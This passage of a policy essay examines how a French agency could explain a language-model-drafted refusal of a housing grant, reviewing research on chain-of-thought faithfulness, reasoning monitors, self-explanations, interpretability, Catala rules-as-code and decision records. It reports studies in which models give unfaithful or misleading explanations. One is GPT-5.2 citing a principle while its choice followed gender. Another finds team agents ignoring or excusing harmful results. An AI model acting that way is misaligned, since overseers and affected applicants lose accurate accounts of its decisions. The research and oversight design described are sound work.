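Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the trace short at various points and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the missing part had made no difference. The trace changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, compared with more than 60 percent on algebra word problems. They also inserted mistakes into the traces and found much the same ranking of tasks.

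They also ruled out two other explanations. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve the model's answers, so the benefit did not come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the trace left performance about the same, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the choice of words.

Newer work supports the reply. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a test in which traces revealed more when the decisive information shaped the intermediate reasoning than when a hint mainly affected the final answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared two ways to detect that a model had used a hint, reading the trace and using a probe, which is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers inside the model. In mathematics, reading the trace could work as well as the probe, because reliance on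 the hint showed up as a step that did not fit.

Ms B.'s case contains both kinds of task. If her income varied, the model would have to average several payslips and compare the result with 1,400 euros, and a wrong sum in the trace would probably lead to a wrong finding. But the model can decide in one word whether the night shifts excuse her resignation, so even if it writes four paragraphs about them, the outcome may not depend on those paragraphs. The trace is therefore likely to be least reliable on the point she disputes. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring the model to compare her situation with specific conditions in a circular, but only if the circular contains such conditions.

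It is less clear whether the reply will hold as models improve. Tasks that once needed written steps may become easy enough for models to do without them. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they tested, but Young found almost no relationship between model size and the share of traces that mentioned a hint. The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right.

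The agency may not see the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text, OpenAI provides only summaries, and Google's programming interface returns a signed code in place of the reasoning. A summary is itself written by a model and can leave out the sentence about the landlord.

### Asking the model afterwards

Officials who want to know why a model proposed a refusal will probably ask it. An early study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the faithfulness of its answers depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust such explanations.

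The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who start from a sensible idea: a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Each model answered and explained itself. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different person, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

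$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors were right 75 percent of the time without the explanation and 82.5 percent with it, the gain would be 0.075 / 0.25, or 30 percent.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, correcting between 11 and 37 percent of the wrong predictions. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer consistently, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that this accounts for less than half of those errors in the two models they examined for this.

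They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better in all five model families, which suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that another model's explanation lacks. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, on gains of 30 to 36 percent. A model with no access to the original computation could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit by writing a sensible explanation of the answer. This weakens the case for treating such explanations as reports of what happened inside the model.

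Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so an official who read only the first answer would have wrongly thought the model followed that principle as a rule.

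The gains also varied by subject, from 43 percent for diabetes diagnoses to 6 percent for moral dilemmas like this one. Whether Ms B. was at fault is arguably closer to a moral judgment than to a diagnosis, so the average gain may overstate how much an account of her refusal would reveal.

Rastogi tested a more specific explanation, in which a model says it rejected an option because some fact was missing. Refusal letters often give such reasons, for instance that the applicant has provided no medical certificate. The models chose between short profiles, mostly in questions about films and people, and then said which option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again.

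In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason had some influence. The result did not replicate with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options instead of four. All the models were small, so larger ones might do better. More worryingly, in about 32 percent of the specific rejections, the fact cited as missing was in the profile. An agency can detect that kind of error by checking the file, without a theory of faithfulness.

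Measurement errors can also mislead researchers. An early version of Rastogi's software misread many answers and recorded that the model had chosen the option it had just rejected. With that error, the study would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to bypass the model's own words by examining the numbers it computes. A probe can show that information about the landlord's complaint is present at some point in the calculation, but a model may represent many facts that never affect its output. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers also alter the calculation. They can blank out part of it or use activation patching, which copies numbers from one run into another.

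To study Ms B.'s refusal, a researcher could run the model once with the landlord's letter and once without it. They could then copy the numbers from one stage of the run without the letter into the same stage of the run with it. If the probability of a refusal fell sharply, that stage would carry much of the letter's influence. The researcher could repeat this at other stages to find where the influence passes through the model.

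Such methods can provide evidence that letters and traces don't contain, but they don't yet produce a readable rule for a case like hers. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied three open reasoning models. In one experiment, an authoritative hint changed some answers to factual questions. A monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the effect.

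A second experiment, on security flaws in software, had the opposite result. Probes and interventions found relevant information inside the models and evidence that it influenced them, but even with the reference answer, a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common result. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report separately whether a trace is visible, whether it is faithful, whether anyone can locate the mechanism and whether a monitor can detect the behaviour. An agency that says it can see a model's reasoning has established only that the trace is visible.

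Other researchers use language models to translate a model's internal states into ordinary sentences, such as "the model is about to soften bad news." *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that such a description can be highly plausible and still unfaithful. It recalls a simple test from earlier research: if a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, the explanation does not depend on the model. It would also credit a description only in proportion to the correct predictions it makes about what happens when someone changes the input or the internal state.

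Even a description taken from inside the model has to pass a counterfactual test. Intervening on internal states also requires the model's weights, which Ms B.'s agency would not have if it rented the model. The agency then could not trace how the model processed the landlord's letter of complaint, but it could still rerun the case without the letter and count the refusals.

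## What an agency would have to build and keep

An agency can rerun Ms B.'s case without the landlord's letter only if it still has her file in the form the model received it, the instructions that went with it, and access to the same model. It is too late to secure these once she asks for an explanation. Much of what she can find out therefore depends on choices the agency makes when it sets up the system, beginning with how much of the work it gives to a language model.

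### Rules as code

A short program can compare Ms B.'s income of 1,350 euros with the limit of 1,400, add up her arrears and check deadlines, and it will give the same answers every time. If the agency uses such a program for everything that can be decided by arithmetic, and uses the model only to word the result, it can explain that part of the decision as fully as the tax office explained Mr K.'s bill.

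The program still has to match the law, and lawyers find this hard to check. One reason is that legal texts start with a general case and then add exceptions, whereas programmers usually have to deal with the special cases first. Denis Merigoux, a researcher at the French computer science institute Inria, explains this in the Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*. He and Huttner, a lawyer, lead the development of Catala, a programming language in which code follows the order of the legal text.

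Suppose one article of the grant rules sets the income limit at 1,400 euros, and a later one raises it to 1,650 for households with two or more children. In Catala, the programmer writes each limit under its own article and marks the second as an exception to the first. If two exceptions apply to the same household and the code doesn't rank them, the program stops with an error, and somebody has to go back to the text of the rules.

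A lawyer and a programmer write the code together, and the programmer adds nothing without the lawyer's approval. Each rule appears next to the article it translates, so anyone can compare the two. When an article is ambiguous, they add a note on the possible readings and leave the choice to whoever uses the program. *Catala* (2021) adds a mathematical proof that the core of the translation into ordinary code is correct, but this can't show that the lawyer understood the article. Merigoux puts the method's fidelity to the law as high as 99 percent, though that looks like an estimate.

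The method takes less work than one might expect. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, describe how they rewrote the calculation of French housing benefits, which pay about 18 billion euros a year to more than 5.5 million recipients. They collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and turned them into 7,000 lines of code in one and a half to two person-months. *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022) prints the law and the code together. The work also exposed mistakes in the law, such as an amount of 459 euros that should have been 59.47, which an order of July 2022 corrected.

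#### Obstacles to automatic explanations

*De la transparence à l'explicabilité automatisée des algorithmes*, a 2024 Inria report listed among Denis Merigoux's publications, divides the obstacles to automated explanation into computing, legal and organisational ones in its subtitle. The housing benefit project had already run into several such obstacles.

CNAF, the family allowance fund, calculates most of these benefits. Its main program, from about 1997, is public, but Merigoux and colleagues found it unreadable. CNAF had not published a newer program, from about 2018, which uses a supplier's proprietary language. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) reports that the tax administration had not released 35,000 lines of its income tax software either.

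Rewriting the code would not remove the other obstacles. The ministries that supervise CNAF had no access to its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect it. When CNAF told them it couldn't implement a rule, they rewrote the rule. Programming choices also affected what claimants had to reveal. One form asked for a date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier. The findings on the ministries come from only four interviews with ten officials, and CNAF's IT department barely responded to the researchers.

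Catala is still some way from routine use. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax administration. The project's software page, Inria's *catala*, warns that the compiler is unstable and lacks some features. Two prototypes listed on code.gouv.fr generate explanations. *catala-explain* works from the trace of rules a program applied, and *catala-dsfr* is a web application for individual explanations. Neither seems to have received new code since about mid-2024.

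An agency would also have to choose how much of the trace to show. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) contrasts the full chain of reasoning with a short explanation that gives only the deciding rule and its facts, such as that a loan applicant's debt ratio of 0.4 was above the limit. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023) tailors explanations of Dutch tax interest to two groups, the experts who build the system and the staff who advise taxpayers. A French agency could put the short version in its letter and keep the full trace for anyone who asks. Even the short version should list every condition the applicant failed.

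Huttner would not extend Catala to law that involves no calculation. A person or a model would therefore have to decide the question of fault, unless the agency adopts a fixed rule on resignations.

### Keeping the wording from changing the result

Even where code determines the outcome, the letter has to report what the code found. The code can send the model a short list of the outcome, each failed condition and the relevant articles. The model writes sentences with placeholders, and the code fills in the figures afterwards, so the model can't turn 1,350 into 1,530. A second program then compares the finished letter with the list and blocks the letter if the outcome differs or if any figure, date or article in it is not on the list.

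This comparison would miss a sentence such as "You also failed to contact your landlord", which adds a ground but contains no figure. To prevent such additions, the agency's lawyers can write a fixed paragraph for each ground and leave the model only the introduction and the practical information. The model then does very little, and an ordinary template would be just as good for many letters under arrangement A. A model may be more useful for restating the letter in simpler words or another language, in a separate text with no legal effect.

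### The decision record

For fault, the agency has no code to disclose, so it has to keep evidence of how it handled the particular case. The decision record for Ms B. would contain at least the following:

| What to store | In Ms B.'s case | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact identifier, not just the product name | Whether the model had changed since the agency tested it |
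| Prompt | The standing instructions and her file, as the model received them | Whether the employer's letter reached the model |
| Retrieved texts | Passages from two circulars, with their dates | Whether the model had an outdated text |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length, random seed if there is one | How to repeat the run |
| Tool calls | The query to the income register and its reply | Where the figure of 1,350 euros came from |
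| Draft | The text before any editing, with the reasoning trace if available | Whether the finding of fault first appeared there |
| Human edits | The official's own findings and each change to the draft | Whether the official added or removed a ground |
| Signatory | Name, time, documents opened | Who decided, and with what information |

An agency can easily store the prompt incorrectly. If it keeps only a scan of the employer's letter, and the software that converted the scan into text skipped a page, someone reading the file could wrongly conclude that the model received that page. The record therefore has to include the converted text.

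The agency can write part of the disclosure once, because it is the same for everyone. Etalab suggests recording, for each algorithm, the point at which it enters the decision, the level of automation, the sources of the data and whether it uses hand-written rules or machine learning. It advises agencies not to leave this to technicians, because the staff who run the service usually know most about the algorithm's effects. The list dates from February 2021 and has no field for a prompt or a model version. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how CNAF's risk score fits alongside random checks and checks triggered by inconsistent data, but a general disclosure of this kind cannot explain what happened to a particular household's file.

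Ms B. may also suspect that someone changed the record after she complained. To guard against this, the agency can compute a digital fingerprint for each entry from its content and the previous fingerprint, and deposit the latest fingerprint with another public body every day. Altering an old entry would then change every later fingerprint, so they would no longer match the deposited copies.

### Why a replay can fail

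A judge with a complete record can read what happened but may not be able to reproduce it. The supplier may have withdrawn the model or changed the hidden instructions it gives the model, and even an unchanged model can produce different outputs from identical input.

Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on the ones before it. If an agent takes 12 steps and has a 98 percent chance of repeating its earlier choice at each one, the chance that it repeats them all is

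$$0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$$

so more than one replay in five would depart from the original. The income register may also have changed in the meantime. Software can deal with that by feeding the agent the stored replies instead of querying the register again. But if the agent asks for a document it didn't open the first time, the record contains no reply to give it.

A single replay doesn't prove much, whether or not it matches the record. A model that proposes a refusal in 82 of 100 runs will usually propose one again, but a different result doesn't prove that the record is false. The agency should run its tests while the original model is still available, because a dispute may well outlast a model version.

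An open-weight model reduces this risk. A model with 175 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 350 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it requires much more expensive equipment, but an agency could rent it for the few cases that need it.

### Checking the sources

Pesch warns that language models often fabricate information even when developers trained them on correct data and users chose a suitable temperature. An agency can catch fabricated citations without using another model. A program can extract each citation from the draft, look it up in the official database or the agency's own list of circulars, and block the letter if the cited text doesn't exist or wasn't in force on the relevant date. This check should have stopped the refusal that cited a missing policy note on Morocco, whether a model or a caseworker made the mistake.

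To check whether a real source supports a claim, the agency can require the model to attach the exact passage it relies on. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the stored text, but an accurate quotation can still lead to a wrong conclusion if it omits context. For example, a circular might state that a resignation normally counts as fault, then make an exception in the next sentence for people whose employer changed their hours. The official therefore has to read the surrounding paragraph, which needs to appear on the same screen as the draft.

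### Recording findings before the draft

In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article from the CNIL's research lab, Barot (2024) identifies two main obstacles to human control: users trust the system too much, and its suggestions are opaque. An agency can address the first by hiding the draft until the official has read the file and recorded a finding on each disputed condition. Two sentences would be enough for the finding on Ms B.'s fault.

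If writing a finding before seeing the draft takes three minutes, an official with 40 drafts a day spends two hours on it, so the agency would have to lower the daily target. In return, the agency gets better evidence of human decision-making than a signature provides. It can also count how often findings and drafts differ before either has influenced the other, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure. Officials could still write something vague and then adopt the draft, so supervisors should occasionally compare the findings with the file. Officials also have to write the finding before they see any summary by the model, or they may only repeat what the summary included.

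### The cost of counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test can show whether the ground in the draft matches what drove the model's proposal. Testing ten facts at 100 runs each, plus 100 runs on the unchanged file, takes

$$10 \times 100 + 100 = 1{,}100$$

runs per case. At an assumed price of one cent per run, that is 11 euros. An agency with 20,000 files a year would pay 220,000 euros to test them all, or 11,000 euros to test the 1,000 most contested. Good candidates are refusals where the official's finding differs from the draft, or where the file contains serious evidence on both sides.

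The agency can save money by starting with 20 runs of each version, or 220 in total. With so few runs, an effect like that of the landlord's letter has a standard error of about 0.13, so small effects can't be distinguished from chance, but a drop in refusals from 82 percent to 31 percent would still be detectable. Repeating only that comparison with 100 more runs per version brings the total to 420. The agency can also save money by stopping each run once the outcome appears. But it must not change the instructions so that the outcome comes first, because a model that normally writes a reasoning trace before deciding might then decide differently.

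The second round is useful even when money is no object. If ten facts have no effect at all and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

treating the tests as independent. Officials who discarded a draft after every first alarm would often do so for no reason.

If the agency confirms that the landlord's noise complaint influenced the model's draft, it should remove the complaint from the prompt and give the case to another official, because the first has already read a persuasive refusal. It shouldn't just add the complaint to the letter as another reason, since noise is irrelevant to both conditions for the grant.

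### A second model as a checker

Having a second language model review each draft would be much cheaper than having a person do it, and would probably catch many errors. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If the drafting model overlooks an important fact in 10 percent of files, and the reviewing model independently misses 10 percent of those omissions, 1 percent of files will contain an undetected error. If the reviewing model instead misses 60 percent of the omissions, because both models tend to overlook the same kinds of facts, 6 percent of files will contain one.

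Dividing the work can create a different problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars a patient, but it could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 points with Opus 4.1, both older models.

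Agents in teams tested the complete system less often and found fewer harmful results. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as someone else's job. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole result and able to change any part of it.

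The study covers only Claude models, and building software differs from checking a housing decision. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffused responsibility explained the results less clearly. A benefit agency could still have the same problem. One model summarises the file, another drafts the letter, a third checks the citations and a fourth checks the tone. All four may do their jobs properly while the employer's letter is left out at the first step. Somebody has to compare the final letter with the original file and have the power to stop the letter from going out. Under arrangement C, that should be the official who signs, with a model as an additional check.

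### Privacy and cost

A complete decision record creates a privacy risk because it may gather medical letters, the applicant's financial history and an official's doubts about the case in one place. Counterfactual tests add to the risk because they process hundreds of altered versions of a real person's file. But the agency already holds most of these documents, so the record can refer to them instead of copying them, as long as nobody can replace them unnoticed. The agency can run the tests on its own computers, or remove names and addresses that don't affect the result. It can delete the record once the time for a challenge has passed and any court case is over.

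Monitoring officials is harder to justify. A log of the documents an official opened would help Ms B. show that nobody read her employer's letter, but managers could also use it to time officials on every page. The agency could limit use of the log to complaints, audits and court cases, and record only whether the official opened a document, not how long they spent on it. Leaving out the reading time would weaken Ms B.'s evidence a little, because an official can open a document without reading it.

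The cost objection is strong if the agency tests every file. A full test costs 11 euros, while a draft that saves 20 minutes of work at 30 euros an hour saves 10. Testing 5 percent of files would bring the average cost down to 55 cents per file handled, plus the cost of building and maintaining the system. A small town might be unable to afford that, but it could share a system with other authorities or have an official write the letters. No authority is obliged to use a drafting model, and the cost of explaining the decisions is part of the cost of using one.

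### What Ms B. would receive

Suppose the agency has withheld the complaint about noise and assigned a second official, who also refuses the grant. A notice adapted from data.gouv.fr's template could read:

> We based this decision partly on an algorithm that helps us examine applications for the emergency housing grant. A language model proposed the outcome and drafted the reasons. An official examined your file and made the decision. The general rules are on our website. Under articles R. 311-3-1-1 and R. 311-3-1-2 of the Code, you can ask the Housing Grants Office for these rules and an explanation of how we applied them to you. If we have not replied within a month of receiving your request, you have two months to contact the CADA.

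The second and third sentences go beyond the template, which asks only for the algorithm's purpose. They tell Ms B. at once that a model did more than summarise her file. If she asks for the details, the agency could answer the four items in the decree as follows:

| Item | Reply |
|---|---|
| Degree and manner of contribution | The model proposed a refusal and drafted the reasons. Before seeing the draft, the official noted that you had resigned without another job and had not first contested the night shifts. The official then saw the test results below, kept to this finding, changed one sentence and signed. |
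| Data and sources | Income of 1,350 euros, from the income register. Three months of arrears, from your landlord's statement. Resignation and move to night shifts, from your employer's letter. |
| Parameters and weighting | Income limit of 1,400 euros: met. Arrears not your own fault: not met. The model has no fixed weight for the night shifts. It proposed a refusal in 31 of 100 runs on your file, in 5 when we changed the resignation to redundancy, and in 52 when we removed your employer's letter. |
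| Operations | A program checked your income. Software added passages from two circulars to the prompt, and the model wrote a draft. A program verified the citations. We had discarded an earlier draft because it depended mainly on a complaint about noise. |

The agency would enclose the standing instructions, the two passages, and the draft with the official's change marked.

In these invented figures, the resignation raised the share of refusals by 26 percentage points and the employer's letter lowered it by 21. The agency can therefore tell Ms B. something about the weight of the night shifts, although it still can't state a rule. These measurements are more useful to her than the word "unknown", but it is uncertain whether a French tribunal would accept them as "weighting".

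They are also awkward for the agency, because they show that the model would have proposed the grant in 69 of 100 runs. The official may still have been right to refuse, but the draft does little to support the refusal, and Ms B. can focus on whether she had to contest the night shifts before resigning. An agency might avoid such tests for this reason, but it would then have less to tell a judge who asks what the model's proposal depended on.

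The components serve different duties, and how much of each the agency needs depends on the arrangement. Under arrangement D, the duty of control seems to require a rule on fault, which none of the components provides.

| Component | Main duty served | A: software decides | B: model summarises | C: model proposes | D: agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Explicit notice | Always | If findings rest on the summary | If the official uses the draft | Always |
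| Rules as code | Rules disclosure, control | Whole outcome | Income test | Income test | Income test |
| Comparison of letter and result | Reasons | Every letter | Computed findings | Computed findings | Computed findings |
| Decision record | Rules disclosure, control | Program version, data, trace | Summary, documents opened | Everything listed above | All steps, but no human edits |
| Source check | Reasons | Fixed paragraphs, once | Official's letter | Every draft | Every letter |
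| Findings recorded first | Human decision | Not applicable | Before the summary | Before the draft | Impossible |
| Counterfactual tests | Rules disclosure, GDPR explanation | Rarely needed | Effect of omitted facts | Contested cases | Before launch, then contested cases |
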